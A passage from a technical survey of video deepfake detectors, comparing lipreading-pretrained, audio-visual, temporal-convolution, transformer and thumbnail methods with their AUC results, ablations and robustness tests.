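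The transformer's result on FaceForensics++ is unusually low, since in-dataset AUCs are often above 0.95. One passage gives an AUC of 0.990 for a run that the results table lists at 0.842. The training curves suggest overfitting. The transformer classified its training images almost perfectly, but its validation loss began to rise after the third of ten epochs.

Across datasets, the transformer's AUC was 0.79 when it trained on FaceForensics++ and was tested on Celeb-DF, and 0.64 in the opposite direction. The researchers suggest that the several manipulation methods in FaceForensics++ prepare a detector better than the single method in Celeb-DF. The threshold also shifted in the second direction, which AUC does not reflect. Accuracy there was 38.8%, far below the 69% from always answering "fake". Choosing a new threshold with a few labelled videos from the new source might recover part of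 that accuracy, but the researchers did not try it. Self-attention did not prevent a large drop across datasets, and because the researchers did not run the CNNs across datasets, it is unclear whether self-attention makes the drop smaller.

The team tried one alternative to averaging, a recurrent network that reads the transformer's features for 16 frames in order. Its validation AUC stayed near 0.5. The result comes from a single run on one dataset with the transformer's weights frozen, so it is weak evidence about the value of temporal information.

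Even the in-dataset differences between the three detectors can't be attributed to attention alone. ViT-B/16 has about 16 times as many parameters as EfficientNet-B0, and more capacity can help a detector or make it overfit. All three networks were pretrained on ImageNet, but pretraining may benefit a transformer more because transformers have fewer built-in assumptions about local image structure. The researchers did not vary the pretraining or train any network from scratch. Identical training settings can also favour one design. The shared learning rate was very low, which may suit a large pretrained transformer better than a small CNN, and EfficientNet-B0's accuracy of 60.7% on Celeb-DF suggests that it had not trained well.

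A cleaner test of global attention would compare two versions of the same transformer, with the same size and pretraining, where one version lets each patch exchange information only with its neighbours. Any difference in cross-dataset AUC would then come from the long-range connections. Testing the role of pretraining would need a separate experiment that starts the same transformer from different weights, such as those of CLIP, an encoder trained on images and their captions.

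## Detectors that first learn how real faces move

A detector trained only to separate real videos from fakes can rely on traces specific to the generators in its training data. Several researchers therefore first trained the network on a different task, such as reading lips or matching voices to faces, using only real footage. These tasks require the network to represent how real mouths and faces move. Generators rarely reproduce this motion perfectly, so unnatural movement can reveal a fake even when the detector has never seen that generator's output.

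In *Lips Don't Lie*, Haliassos, Vougioukas and colleagues (2020) focused on the mouth because most face forgeries alter it to fit another identity, expression or speech. They noticed that some fake mouths did not close fully on certain sounds, moved at an uneven speed, or changed the shape of the lips and teeth from frame to frame, even when the person was silent. Compression and blur damage fine pixel detail but leave such movements largely intact.

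### LipForensics: lipreading before detection

LipForensics takes 25 consecutive frames, about a second of video. Software aligns each face to an average face and cuts out a greyscale square around the mouth. The alignment removes differences in the head's position, tilt and size but keeps the motion of the mouth. The clip has 25 × 88 × 88 = 193,600 values, about as many as a single 256 × 256 colour image, but it contains motion instead of colour and most of the face.

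The network's feature extractor is a CNN, ResNet-18, whose first layer also spans neighbouring frames. It turns each frame into 512 numbers, which a temporal convolutional network combines across frames using filters of several lengths. The temporal network has four blocks, and each one spaces its filter inputs twice as far apart as the block before, so later blocks relate more distant moments. The full network then averages the result over time, and a final layer produces the answer.

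Training has two stages. In the first, the feature extractor and temporal network learn lipreading on Lipreading in the Wild (LRW), a collection of more than 500,000 clips of real speakers, each labelled with the word spoken. The loss is cross-entropy over the possible words. To tell similar words apart, the network must encode small movements of the lips, teeth and tongue. In the second stage, the researchers replace the word classifier with a real-or-fake classifier and train on FaceForensics++. They freeze the feature extractor and train only the temporal network and the new classifier, which contain 24.8 million of the 36 million parameters.

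Freezing the extractor matters because it could otherwise learn to detect pixel traces left by the generators used in training. Blending seams and unusual textures are of little use for lipreading, so a frozen lipreading extractor passes little of that evidence to the temporal network. To test this, Haliassos's team trained one version from random weights and another that started from the lipreading weights with no layers frozen. They compared both with Xception and with the blending-border detector Face X-ray. The first column averages the cross-manipulation results for the four FaceForensics++ methods. For the other columns, each detector trained on all four.

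| Detector | Cross-manipulation AUC (mean) | Celeb-DF v2 | DFDC | FaceShifter | DeeperForensics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xception | 77.9 | 73.7 | 70.9 | 72.0 | 84.5 |
| Face X-ray | 94.9 | 79.5 | 65.5 | 92.8 | 86.8 |
| LipForensics network, no pretraining | 86.7 | 62.5 | 65.5 | 84.7 | 84.8 |
| Pretrained, all layers fine-tuned | 94.4 | 70.7 | 70.9 | 93.9 | 95.7 |
| LipForensics (pretrained, extractor frozen) | 97.1 | 82.4 | 73.5 | 97.1 | 97.6 |

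On Celeb-DF, pretraining on lipreading raised the AUC by 8.2 points, and freezing added another 11.7. Without pretraining, the network scored lower there than Xception, which sees one frame at a time, so access to motion alone was not enough. Freezing helped less on DFDC, by 2.6 points. FaceShifter and DeeperForensics both reuse the real videos of FaceForensics++, so the high scores on them reflect performance on new generators but familiar footage. Celeb-DF and DFDC also change the filming conditions, to which the researchers attribute the lower scores. Their DFDC test left out videos with several people and those in which face or landmark detection failed, so it was probably easier than the full set.

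LipForensics had its weakest cross-manipulation result on FaceSwap, scoring 90.1 against 93.2 for Face X-ray. Its score rose to 95.1 after training on more varied data from five other forgery methods. *SpeechForensics* (2025), a later detector built on speech representations, also scored lowest on FaceSwap, at 91.1. Its developers suggest that FaceSwap produces more accurate lips because it uses the landmarks of the target's face.

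The benefit comes from the lipreading task more than from the amount of pretraining data. Haliassos and colleagues pretrained a large video network, ip-CSN-152, on about 300,000 clips of human actions, which raised its accuracy on FaceShifter from 68.2% to 73.9%. Pretraining it on 65 million social media clips gave only 66.1%. Lipreading raised the LipForensics network from 62.5% to 83.2%, and freezing brought it to 87.5%. The networks differ in design, so this comparison does not fully isolate the effect of the pretraining task, but the gap is wide. Accuracy also depended on the long-range temporal network. A fine-tuned lipreading network that could compare only neighbouring frames reached 67.1% on FaceShifter, and adding the long-range temporal network raised this to 83.2%.

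### RealForensics: learning from sound, detecting from pictures

Training a network to lipread requires a word label for every clip. *Leveraging Real Talking Faces via Self-Supervision for Robust Forgery Detection* (Haliassos, Mira and colleagues, 2022) removed this requirement by using the soundtrack as the training signal. Its detector, RealForensics, learns from the same LRW videos without the labels, and from the whole face instead of the mouth.

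In the first stage, one network processes 25 video frames and another processes the matching sound, converted into a spectrogram that shows the strength of each frequency over time. Each network exists in two copies, a student and a teacher. The video student predicts the audio teacher's output, and the audio student predicts the video teacher's output:

**L = ½‖T_video − P_audio‖² + ½‖T_audio − P_video‖²**

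T is a teacher's output and P is a student's prediction, with one vector for each video frame. Gradient descent updates only the students. Each teacher weight ψ then moves slightly towards the matching student weight θ:

**ψ ← 0.999ψ + 0.001θ**

Each update moves the teacher's weights only slightly toward the student's. For example, if a teacher weight is 0.500 and the student's is 0.600, the new teacher weight is 0.5001. These slow changes give the students stable targets. To predict features of the sound from the picture, the video student must represent what the two share, such as mouth movements, emotion and the speaker's identity. Training also hides random parts of the students' inputs so that the network cannot depend on one region, such as the mouth.

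The networks could reduce the loss to zero by all giving the same output for every clip. To prevent this, the researchers add a predictor, a small extra network, to each student. When they removed it and used no contrasting examples, the outputs collapsed to a constant. The predictor is a single transformer block, so its output for one frame can draw on the others. Replacing it with a network that handles each frame separately lowered accuracy on FaceShifter from 97.1% to 91.8%. Attention therefore improved the training, although the detector that runs at test time is a CNN.

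In the second stage, the researchers discard the audio networks and initialize the detector with the video student's weights. The detector learns to classify videos as real or fake and, for real videos only, to predict the output of the frozen video teacher. The loss is the sum of the two errors. The prediction task keeps the detector close to what it learned from real faces, much as freezing does in LipForensics, but every layer can still adapt. Each training batch contains 32 fake clips and 256 real ones. Because the detector needs no sound at test time, it works on datasets without audio, such as FaceForensics++.

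RealForensics reached an AUC of 86.9 on Celeb-DF and 75.9 on DFDC, while the same CNN trained only on FaceForensics++ scored 69.4 and 68.1. Most of the gain came from transferring the weights from the first stage. On FaceShifter, accuracy was 82.1% for the plain CNN, 95.0% for the version with transferred weights and 97.1% for the full method. Learning from sound also helped, since a version that learned from the pictures alone reached 92.9%.

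On FaceSwap, the AUC was 97.1 with full faces and 88.9 with mouth crops. Lipreading works better with mouth crops, perhaps because the eyes contribute little to it, while an expression that involves the eyes also affects the voice.

The choice of real footage also had a large effect. When Haliassos and colleagues replaced LRW with VoxCeleb2, a collection of about a million clips of people talking, the AUC fell from 86.9 to 82.9 on Celeb-DF but rose from 75.9 to 78.9 on DFDC. These changes are as large as many of the gaps between published detectors.

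### Learning natural consistency without sound or labels

Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Natural Consistency Representation for Face Forgery Video Detection*, train their natural consistency transformer (NACO) on VoxCeleb2 video frames without labels or sound. A small CNN extracts features from each of 20 consecutive frames, and a 12-layer vision transformer relates the features across the clip.

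Two tasks train it. For the first, the researchers set half of the frame features to zero, and the network predicts the missing features from the rest of the clip. Its loss is the squared error on the hidden features. The second task teaches the network to recognise the natural order of frames. The researchers shuffle a clip and train the network to place its representation away from those of clips in their original order:

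**L_order = −log [ exp(s⁺/τ) / (exp(s⁺/τ) + Σ exp(s⁻/τ)) ]**

Here s⁺ is the similarity between two clips in natural order, s⁻ is the similarity between a natural and a shuffled clip, and τ is 0.5. If s⁺ is 0.8 and the only s⁻ is 0.2, the loss is 0.26. If both are 0.5, the network does not distinguish natural from shuffled clips, and the loss is 0.69. The total loss is the loss from the first task plus half of this loss.

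Zhang's team then freezes the network and trains only a two-layer classifier on FaceForensics++, so examples of fakes cannot change the features. Using both tasks gave an AUC of 89.5 on Celeb-DF, compared with 80.6 for the prediction task alone and 79.2 for the ordering task alone.

The three methods gain similar amounts from pretraining, despite their different tasks and networks.

| Detector | Pretraining signal | Celeb-DF v2: without → with | DFDC: without → with |
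|---|---|---|---|
| LipForensics | Labelled words | 62.5 → 82.4 | 65.5 → 73.5 |
| RealForensics | Matching sound | 69.4 → 86.9 | 68.1 → 75.9 |
| Natural consistency | Hidden features and frame order | 67.9 → 89.5 | 69.4 → 76.7 |

The gains are 17 to 22 points on Celeb-DF and 7 to 8 on DFDC. This agreement is good evidence that real footage helps detectors generalise, but weaker evidence about which pretraining task is best. Both RealForensics and the natural consistency transformer also improved as the researchers added real videos. Adding the videos as ordinary training examples, without the self-supervised tasks, helped the RealForensics CNN much less.

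### Tests with corrupted video

Videos on social media have usually gone through compression, resizing or editing. To measure the effect, Haliassos and colleagues trained detectors on uncompressed FaceForensics++ videos and tested them on copies with seven kinds of damage, each at five levels of severity. They took the set of corruptions from DeeperForensics-1.0 and removed any similar effects from the training data. The later teams repeated the test, with these average AUCs over the five levels:

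| Corruption | Xception | Face X-ray | LipForensics | RealForensics | Natural consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.8 | 99.8 | 99.9 | 99.8 | 99.9 |
| Colour saturation | 99.3 | 97.6 | 99.9 | 99.8 | 98.9 |
| Contrast | 98.6 | 88.5 | 99.6 | 99.6 | 98.2 |
| Blocks covering parts of the image | 99.7 | 99.1 | 87.4 | 98.9 | 98.4 |
| Random noise | 53.8 | 49.8 | 73.8 | 79.7 | 86.5 |
| Blur | 60.2 | 63.8 | 96.1 | 95.3 | 96.2 |
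| Pixelation | 74.2 | 88.6 | 95.6 | 98.4 | 98.6 |
| Video compression | 62.1 | 55.2 | 95.6 | 97.6 | 96.7 |

Xception and Face X-ray fell close to chance under noise and compression, while LipForensics lost only 4.3 points under compression. But the detectors had not seen this damage in training, and training on compressed video narrows the gap. When trained and tested on heavily compressed FaceForensics++, Xception reached 92.0 and LipForensics 98.1.

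Block distortion, by contrast, lowered LipForensics to 87.4 and barely affected Xception, presumably because blocks can hide the mouth while leaving usable traces elsewhere. The LipForensics researchers argue that forgers would avoid such an obvious distortion, but a hand or a microphone can also cover a mouth in ordinary footage. RealForensics, which uses the whole face, scored 98.9 under block distortion.

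The natural consistency transformer has the highest average over the seven corruptions, 96.2 against 95.6 for RealForensics. That lead comes from its result on random noise, and RealForensics averages slightly higher on the other six corruptions.

### Still mouths, hidden mouths and newer lip-sync

LipForensics would probably miss a fake in which the mouth is hidden or unaltered, as its developers acknowledge. Many of its errors involved fast head movements, unusual poses or very little mouth movement, although most one-second clips contain some mouth movement even when nobody speaks. Neither LipForensics nor RealForensics can score a single image. The RealForensics team warns that its detector often gives wrong answers with high confidence, so a score of 0.99 does not mean a video is 99% likely to be fake.

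Later tests of the two detectors gave mixed results. In *DeepFake Doctor*, Klemt, Segna and Rohrbach (2025) retrained both detectors on FakeAVCeleb and on DeepSpeak v1, a newer dataset with five video manipulation methods. LipForensics and RealForensics beat the audio-visual models on average when trained on one dataset and tested on the other, even though the researchers assigned them chance-level scores for real video with a cloned voice, which they cannot detect. Scores were lower when a whole family of fakes, such as all lip-sync or all face animation, was missing from the training data, and lower still on DeepSpeak v1, so the methods generalise less well to newer manipulations.

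She, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ariadne's Thread of LipSync*, argue that better lip-sync generators are removing the cues such detectors rely on. Diffusion generators, which build an image by removing noise step by step, produce detailed textures and steadier lips. The team tested the released LipForensics and RealForensics models on three collections of lip-sync and talking-head videos.

| Test collection | LipForensics | RealForensics |
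|---|---|---|
| AVLips (older generators, including Wav2Lip) | 81.97 | 89.25 |
| TalkHeadBench (diffusion generators) | 90.63 | 79.01 |
| LipSync-A (a mix of old and new generators) | 89.85 | 67.03 |

RealForensics does worse on the diffusion videos than on AVLips, as expected from the argument, but LipForensics does better. The collections also differ in their real footage, so the generator may not explain either change. The RealForensics figures need particular caution because She and colleagues measured only 67.08 for it on Celeb-DF, far below the original 86.9, while LipForensics scored 80.83, close to its original 82.4. They used 980 Celeb-DF videos instead of 518, and the way they prepared the videos may also have affected the result.

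She's team proposes a cue that may be harder for generators to copy. In natural speech, the head moves slightly with the rhythm of the words, while lip-sync software usually creates the lips from the audio and takes the head pose from elsewhere. Their detector, LipDA, represents the lips and the head movement as two vectors, which training brings together for real videos and pushes apart for fakes. Using only the picture, it scored between 97.83 and 99.59 on the three collections. However, LipDA was trained on LipSync-A and the released versions of the older detectors were not, so the comparison favours LipDA. Removing the head-movement branch lowered its accuracy on AVLips from 97.90% to 74.78%. LipDA does worse when the speaker keeps still, looks down for a long time or has part of the face covered.

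## Detectors that compare frames over time

LipForensics and RealForensics learned facial movement from real footage before they were trained on any fakes. A more direct approach is to train a network on short clips labelled real or fake and let it learn to detect unnatural changes between frames. The standard network for this is a 3D CNN, whose filters extend over time as well as height and width. For example, a 3 × 3 × 3 filter covers a 3 × 3 area in each of three successive frames.

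Such a network has access to motion but may make little use of it. Zheng, Bao and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Temporal Coherence for More General Video Face Forgery Detection*, point out that a forged clip contains both spatial traces, such as blending borders and blur, and temporal ones, such as flicker. The spatial traces are usually stronger and may be enough to separate the training videos, so the network can reach a low training loss without learning much about time. When Zheng's team trained a 3D ResNet-50 on FaceForensics++ with only real-or-fake labels, its features still grouped the fakes by manipulation method, as did those of a 2D ResNet-50, which has no access to motion. Both networks had learned traces specific to each method, which a new method may not leave.

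### FTCN: filters that cover only time

Zheng's team responded by removing the network's spatial filters. Their fully temporal convolutional network (FTCN) starts from the 3D ResNet-50 and sets the height and width of every filter to 1, so a 3 × 1 × 1 filter compares one position with the same position in the neighbouring frames. For example, if a point on the cheek has a brightness of 100, 100, 100 over three frames of a real clip and 100, 106, 99 in a flickering fake, a filter with the weights −1, 2, −1 gives 0 for the real clip and 13 for the fake. The same filter cannot find a blending border, because that requires comparing the cheek with the skin beside it. FTCN still mixes neighbouring positions a little, because it shrinks the grid by keeping the largest value in each small area.

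The network takes 32 consecutive frames and reduces them to 16 time slices of 2,048 numbers each. Its filters mostly compare nearby frames, so they can miss slow changes, such as a mole or wrinkle that gradually disappears. Zheng's team therefore added a temporal transformer, which treats each slice as a token and uses one layer of self-attention to compare every slice with every other. The two parts train together with cross-entropy and need no pretraining.

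To isolate the effect of each part, the researchers trained several versions on Face2Face alone and tested them on the other FaceForensics++ methods.

| Version, trained on Face2Face | DeepFakes | FaceSwap | NeuralTextures | Mean AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3D ResNet-50 without temporal filters | 77.9 | 53.6 | 79.1 | 70.2 |
| Ordinary 3D ResNet-50 | 80.0 | 89.5 | 91.6 | 87.0 |
| FTCN without the transformer | 98.0 | 95.9 | 96.0 | 96.6 |
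| FTCN with the transformer | 98.1 | 99.6 | 98.0 | 98.6 |

The ordinary 3D network used temporal information, since it beat the version without temporal filters by 17 points. Removing the spatial filters raised the score by almost 10 more points. Adding the transformer raised it by 2, mostly on FaceSwap, but a second or third transformer layer lowered it slightly.

FTCN is also a smaller network than the 3D ResNet-50, and a smaller network may overfit less. Zheng's team tested this explanation with a narrower 3D ResNet-50 that had about as many parameters as FTCN. It averaged 89.6 over all four methods, including Face2Face, while FTCN without the transformer averaged 97.5. Versions whose filters ran only along the height or only along the width had the same size and needed the same computation as FTCN, but averaged 77.1 and 83.4. The team also scrambled the pixels of every frame in the same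 pattern, which destroyed the face but preserved how each pixel changed over time. FTCN still averaged 95.8, so it must rely mostly on changes at single points.

The way the researchers chose training checkpoints favours all these scores. For each version, they kept the checkpoint with the best average on validation videos from all four methods, including the supposedly unseen ones. This affects the scores more than the differences between versions.

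In the usual cross-manipulation test, FTCN averaged 99.7, compared with 97.1 for LipForensics. FTCN reached 98.8 on both FaceShifter and DeeperForensics, but 86.9 on Celeb-DF and 74.0 on the early release of DFDC. It did much worse on fakes collected from the internet.

### AltFreezing: training space and time in turn

Removing the spatial filters is risky if generators learn to produce smooth video. In *AltFreezing for More General Video Face Forgery Detection*, Wang, Bao and colleagues (2023) note that some programs already generate whole clips instead of separate frames, and that these clips may be coherent over time but still contain spatial traces. Their method, AltFreezing, keeps both the spatial and temporal filters and changes only the training.

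They use a 3D ResNet-50 in which each filter covers either space (1 × 3 × 3) or time (3 × 1 × 1). This divides the weights into a spatial group, θ_S, and a temporal group, θ_T. Training runs in cycles of 21 steps. In the first 20, the spatial weights stay fixed and the temporal weights change:

**θ_T ← θ_T − α ∂L/∂θ_T**

In the last step, the temporal weights stay fixed and the spatial ones change:

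**θ_S ← θ_S − α ∂L/∂θ_S**

L is the cross-entropy loss and α is the learning rate. While the spatial filters are frozen, the network can lower its loss only by making better use of changes over time. The temporal filters get more training steps because spatial traces are easier to learn. Layers that cover neither space nor time, such as those with 1 × 1 × 1 filters, are updated in every step.

When trained on FaceForensics++ and tested on Celeb-DF, AltFreezing reached an AUC of 86.4, compared with 81.8 for ordinary training. Freezing one group of filters throughout training did worse than either, scoring 76.8 with the spatial filters frozen and 80.6 with the temporal filters frozen. The gain depends heavily on the 20:1 ratio, since ratios of 10:1 and 30:1 scored 83.4 and 82.1, only slightly above ordinary training. The researchers compared the ratios on Celeb-DF, the same dataset they use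 to show the method's advantage, so part of the 4.6-point gain may come from a ratio that happens to suit that dataset.

Wang's team then added fakes made from real clips to the training data. They made temporal fakes by dropping or repeating a few frames. They made spatial fakes by pasting a region from one real clip into another with the same mask in every frame, which leaves a blending border but no flicker. Training with both kinds raised the AUC on Celeb-DF from 86.4 to 89.5. Training with only the temporal fakes lowered it to 84.5, so the improvement on this dataset came from the spatial fakes. Blending each frame independently, as earlier image-based methods do, lowered the AUC to 78.6. Training on dropped frames may also teach the detector to flag real videos that lost frames in streaming, and the published robustness test does not include lost frames.

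The researchers also tested whether the network had learned both kinds of evidence. They made one test set of real clips with dropped or repeated frames and another of clips with a steady blended region, and left these artificial fakes out of training.

| Detector | Only temporal flaws | Only spatial flaws |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary 3D ResNet-50 | 76.5 | 71.5 |
| FTCN | 74.8 | 75.8 |
| AltFreezing | 80.6 | 84.5 |

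AltFreezing scored higher on both sets, as intended. The other two rows fit poorly with the original explanation that ordinary 3D networks neglect time. The ordinary 3D network scored higher on the temporal flaws than on the spatial ones, and slightly outscored FTCN on the temporal flaws. FTCN may have scored low there because a dropped frame causes one sudden jump rather than continuous flicker. Together with Zheng's ablation, these results suggest that ordinary 3D networks underuse temporal evidence but do not ignore it.

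### What attention across frames costs

Transformers can compare moments in time without stacks of filters, but the number of comparisons grows quickly. Sixteen frames of 196 patches give 3,136 tokens. In joint attention, every token is compared with every other, wherever and whenever it occurs:

**(16 × 196)² = 3,136² ≈ 9.8 million pairs**

Separate attention splits this into two steps. A patch first attends to the 196 patches in its own frame, and then to the 16 patches at its own position in the different frames:

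**16 × 196² + 196 × 16² = 614,656 + 50,176 ≈ 0.66 million pairs**

Separate attention reduces the number of pairs about fifteenfold, and the reduction grows with the length of the clip. For 32 frames, joint attention needs 39.3 million pairs and separate attention needs 1.4 million. However, separate attention can't directly compare, for example, the mouth in the first frame with the chin in the ninth, so that information has to pass through an intermediate token. It also works best when the face stays in place, because if the head moves, the same patch position may show the lips in one frame and the cheek in the next.

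### LTTD: following one patch through the clip

Comparisons over time account for only 50,176 of those pairs. In *Delving into Sequential Patches for Deepfake Detection*, Guan, Zhou and colleagues (2022) built a detector called LTTD that makes these comparisons first and compares different parts of the face only at the end. They reasoned that a generator alters each frame independently, so even a small piece of skin should change unnaturally over time. A network that processes one small piece at a time also cannot rely on the overall look of the face, which may differ between datasets.

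LTTD divides each of 16 consecutive frames into 196 patches and groups the patches by position, which gives 196 sequences of 16 patches. The same transformer processes each sequence separately, and an extra token in each one summarizes how that position changed. Alongside the transformer, small 3D filters extract fine detail from neighbouring pixels and frames. The model converts their output to weights between 0 and 1 and multiplies the patch tokens by these weights. The filters also help when a slight camera movement shifts the face between frames.

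The network then has to decide which positions are suspicious. Background moves less than a mouth, so a fixed standard for every patch would fail. Guan's team instead trained the network to give similar features to positions with the same status, altered or unaltered, and different features to positions with different status. For positions p and q, the target similarity is

**s\* = 2(1 − |m_p − m_q|) − 1**

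where m is the extent to which the forger changed the patch, from 0 to 1. Two unaltered patches have a target of 1, and an altered and an unaltered patch have a target of −1. The penalty for each pair is

**max(|s − s\*| − 0.1, 0)²**

where s is the cosine similarity of the two patches' features. If an altered and an unaltered patch have a similarity of 0.5, the penalty is (1.5 − 0.1)² = 1.96. The sum of these penalties, multiplied by 0.001, joins the cross-entropy loss. As in the mask-trained CNNs of Dang's team, this requires the original of every fake. Finally, three transformer layers combine the 196 summaries into a single answer.

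After training on FaceForensics++, LTTD had an average AUC of 92.8 on FaceShifter, DFDC and DeeperForensics. When the researchers replaced the patch-sequence transformer with ordinary patch tokens and transformer layers, the average fell to 88.5. Most of the difference came from DFDC, where the score dropped from 80.4 to 70.1. Removing the loss for matching positions lowered the average only to 91.2. The replaced part included the 3D filters, so the test does not separate their effect from that of attention over time.

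ViViT, a general video transformer with joint attention, in which every patch attends to every other patch across all frames, averaged 78.1 on the same three datasets. A small vision transformer that saw only single frames averaged 73.9. ViViT's gain of about 4 points was much smaller than that of LTTD, which makes fewer comparisons, although the networks differ in other ways too.

### ISTVT: attention to differences between frames

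*ISTVT* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2023) uses separate spatial and temporal attention throughout the network. Its self-subtract mechanism subtracts the features of neighbouring frames so that temporal attention works on what has changed. If a feature at one position has the values 5, 5, 6 and 5 in four frames, the differences are 0, 1 and −1. The subtraction removes the constant part, which mostly describes the person's face, and leaves the brief disturbance. Separating the two kinds of attention also lets the researchers draw two maps for each video, showing which areas mattered within frames and which mattered across them.

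ISTVT performed best on the dataset it was trained on, FaceForensics++, where it correctly classified 99.00% of lightly compressed and 96.15% of heavily compressed videos. Its AUC was 84.1 on Celeb-DF and 74.2 on DFDC, which it was not trained on. In the comparison published with TALL, a thumbnail method, the transformer Swin-B scored 83.1 and 73.0 on the same two datasets using single frames. ISTVT's advantage of about one point is small given that it uses 456 billion arithmetic operations to Swin-B's 48 billion. Because the two networks have different designs, the comparison cannot show how much ISTVT's temporal attention or subtraction contributes.

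### TALL: four frames in one image

Xu, Liang and colleagues (2023) avoid the heavy computation of video networks by giving an image network several frames at once. Their method, Thumbnail Layout (*TALL*), shrinks four consecutive frames to 112 × 112 pixels each and arranges them two by two in a 224 × 224 image. This image has as many pixels as a single full-size frame, so processing it takes the same amount of computation. The method also blanks out a square at the same place in all four frames, which encourages the network to use evidence from other areas.

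Any image network can process a thumbnail, but Xu's team prefers Swin, a windowed transformer. Swin divides the image into a grid of 56 × 56 tokens, then merges neighbouring tokens to give grids of 28 × 28, 14 × 14 and 7 × 7 in later stages. TALL-Swin enlarges the windows to 14 × 14 tokens in the first three stages. In the first stage, each window lies inside one frame, except in alternate layers, where Swin shifts the windows and some straddle two frames. By the third stage, one window covers the whole thumbnail, so every token can attend to all the others, including those from other frames.

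| Network | Frames seen together | Billions of operations | Celeb-DF | DFDC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3D ResNet-50 | Several | 296.6 | 79.63 | 67.73 |
| ViViT | Several | 628 | 86.96 | 74.61 |
| Swin-B | One | 47.5 | 83.13 | 73.01 |
| Swin-B with thumbnails, no blanked squares | Four | 47.5 | 87.60 | 74.32 |
| TALL-Swin | Four | 47.5 | 90.79 | 76.78 |

Thumbnails added 4.5 points on Celeb-DF and 1.3 on DFDC, and the blanked squares added 3.2 and 2.5, respectively. Thumbnails also improved ResNet-50, EfficientNet-B4 and ViT-B on both datasets. In a follow-up, Xu (2024) again says that the drawback of 3D CNNs and video transformers is the computing resources and time they require.

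It is less clear how much of the improvement comes from motion. The AUC on Celeb-DF was 85.85 with the four frames in random order and 86.65 in reverse order, so more than half of the gain over single frames remained without the correct order. The network could still detect flicker, because a patch that changes brightness does so in any order. But seeing four faces instead of one may also help by itself, much as averaging frame scores does.

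Shrinking the frames discards fine detail. A three-by-three layout scored 83.18 on Celeb-DF and a four-by-four layout 80.18, below the single-frame network. Keeping four frames at full size raised the score only slightly, from 87.60 to 88.15, and nearly quadrupled the number of operations. The loss of detail matters more in heavily compressed video. TALL-Swin classified 92.82% of videos correctly when trained and tested on heavily compressed video from FaceForensics++, compared with 94.20% for LipForensics and 96.15% for ISTVT.

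### Video-level blending: training fakes whose features drift

FTCN, AltFreezing, LTTD and TALL change the network, its training schedule or its input. In *Generalizing Deepfake Video Detection with Plug-and-Play*, Yan, Zhao and colleagues (2024) focus on the fakes used for training. They found that in recent forgeries, eyes, noses and mouths change slightly in position and shape from frame to frame, even when the person is almost still. They call this facial feature drift and attribute it to swapping the face one frame at a time.

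Their method imitates the drift in real videos, so that the detector learns the flaw itself instead of one generator's version of it. For every frame, the program chooses a small random rotation, change of scale and shift, and warps the frame accordingly. It then builds a soft mask around each of four kinds of facial feature: eyes, eyebrows, nose and mouth. At a distance d from the nearest landmark of the feature r, the mask's value is

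**M_r = 1 − clip(d / f_r, 0, 1)**

The clip function limits its input to between 0 and 1, and f_r is the distance at which the mask fades out. The program blends the warped frame into the original through each mask and takes a weighted average of the four results:

**I′_r = M_r · I_warp + (1 − M_r) · I**

**I′ = Σ α_r I′_r, with Σ α_r = 1**

With a fade-out distance of 20, a pixel 5 pixels from a mouth landmark has a mask value of 0.75. If its brightness is 100 in the original and 120 in the warped frame, the mouth blend gives 115. If the pixel lies outside the other three masks and each feature has a weight of 0.25, the final value is 0.25 × 115 + 0.75 × 100 = 103.75. This change is hard to see in a still image, but the next frame has its own random warp, so the mouth wobbles when the clip plays.

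Yan's team used these clips to train a detector based on CLIP, an image encoder. The encoder stays frozen, and small added modules, called adapters, process space and time with separate filters and exchange information through cross-attention. The researchers added the parts one at a time:

| Version | Celeb-DF v2 | WildDeepfake |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP encoder alone | 0.900 | 0.794 |
| With adapters | 0.926 | 0.842 |
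| With adapters and drifting fakes | 0.947 | 0.848 |

The drifting fakes added 2.1 points on Celeb-DF but only 0.6 on WildDeepfake, a dataset collected from the internet. The adapters' own gain comes from spatial and temporal filters together, so it does not measure the contribution of the temporal filters alone. In a separate experiment, adding a temporal layer to a pretrained image encoder did not improve results.

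The researchers also trained the detector on self-blended images, in which the program blends a face with an altered copy of itself. They kept the alteration fixed through the clip so that it added no temporal flaw. The detector then scored 0.902 on Celeb-DF and 0.815 on DFDC, compared with 0.947 and 0.843 when trained on the drifting fakes. Training on both kinds gave 0.951 and 0.846. The flaw's movement therefore seems to matter more than its appearance, at least for this detector. To check that the temporal adapter responds to change, they fed the network a video made of one repeated frame, and the adapter's output was zero.

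Training on the drifting fakes also seems to help against newer software. Yan's team tested detectors on FaceForensics++ footage altered with eight face-swap programs. Their detector, trained on drift, averaged an AUC of 0.942, compared with 0.859 for the released AltFreezing model. AltFreezing's scores ranged from 0.958 on FSGAN to 0.605 on e4s, where Yan's detector scored 0.980. AltFreezing did better on BlendFace, with 0.951 against 0.906. The two detectors also differ in size and pretraining, which may account for part of the average gap.

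### Frame spacing, clip length and damaged video

LTTD loses accuracy when it skips frames. With 16 consecutive frames, its average AUC was 92.8 over DFDC, DeeperForensics and its training dataset, FaceForensics++. The average fell to 90.9 with every second frame and 87.6 with every fourth, even though the clip then covered four times as much of the video. On DFDC alone, the score fell from 80.4 to 73.0. Yan's detector trains on frames that are much further apart, using eight neighbouring frames from the standard sample of 32 evenly spaced ones. It can do this because its artificial drift is independent in every frame and therefore visible at any spacing, but the wide spacing probably means that it relies on coarser changes than LTTD does.

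Short clips are a particular problem for FTCN. Without the transformer, it averaged 87.7 with eight frames, 96.4 with 16, 97.5 with 32 and 97.9 with 64. LTTD's average varied less, from 91.1 with eight frames to 92.9 with 32. Long clips use more memory, and the face may move too far to stay within a single crop. Some test videos also cut to another scene, which looks like a drastic change between frames. Guan's team kept its clips under a second partly to avoid this.

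Cropping can also create temporal flaws. A face detector run separately on each frame places the box slightly differently each time, so even a real face seems to jitter. LTTD therefore uses one box for all the frames in a clip. AltFreezing aligns every frame to an average face, which steadies the head but depends on accurate landmarks.

Image damage affects the detectors unequally. These AUCs come from the corruption test used for LipForensics, averaged over five levels of severity:

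| Corruption | FTCN | LTTD | TALL-Swin |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.4 | 99.4 | 100.0 |
| Random noise | 53.1 | 82.6 | 85.3 |
| Blur | 95.8 | 97.5 | 97.6 |
| Video compression | 86.4 | 95.0 | 98.1 |
| Average of all seven corruptions | 89.5 | 95.0 | 97.1 |

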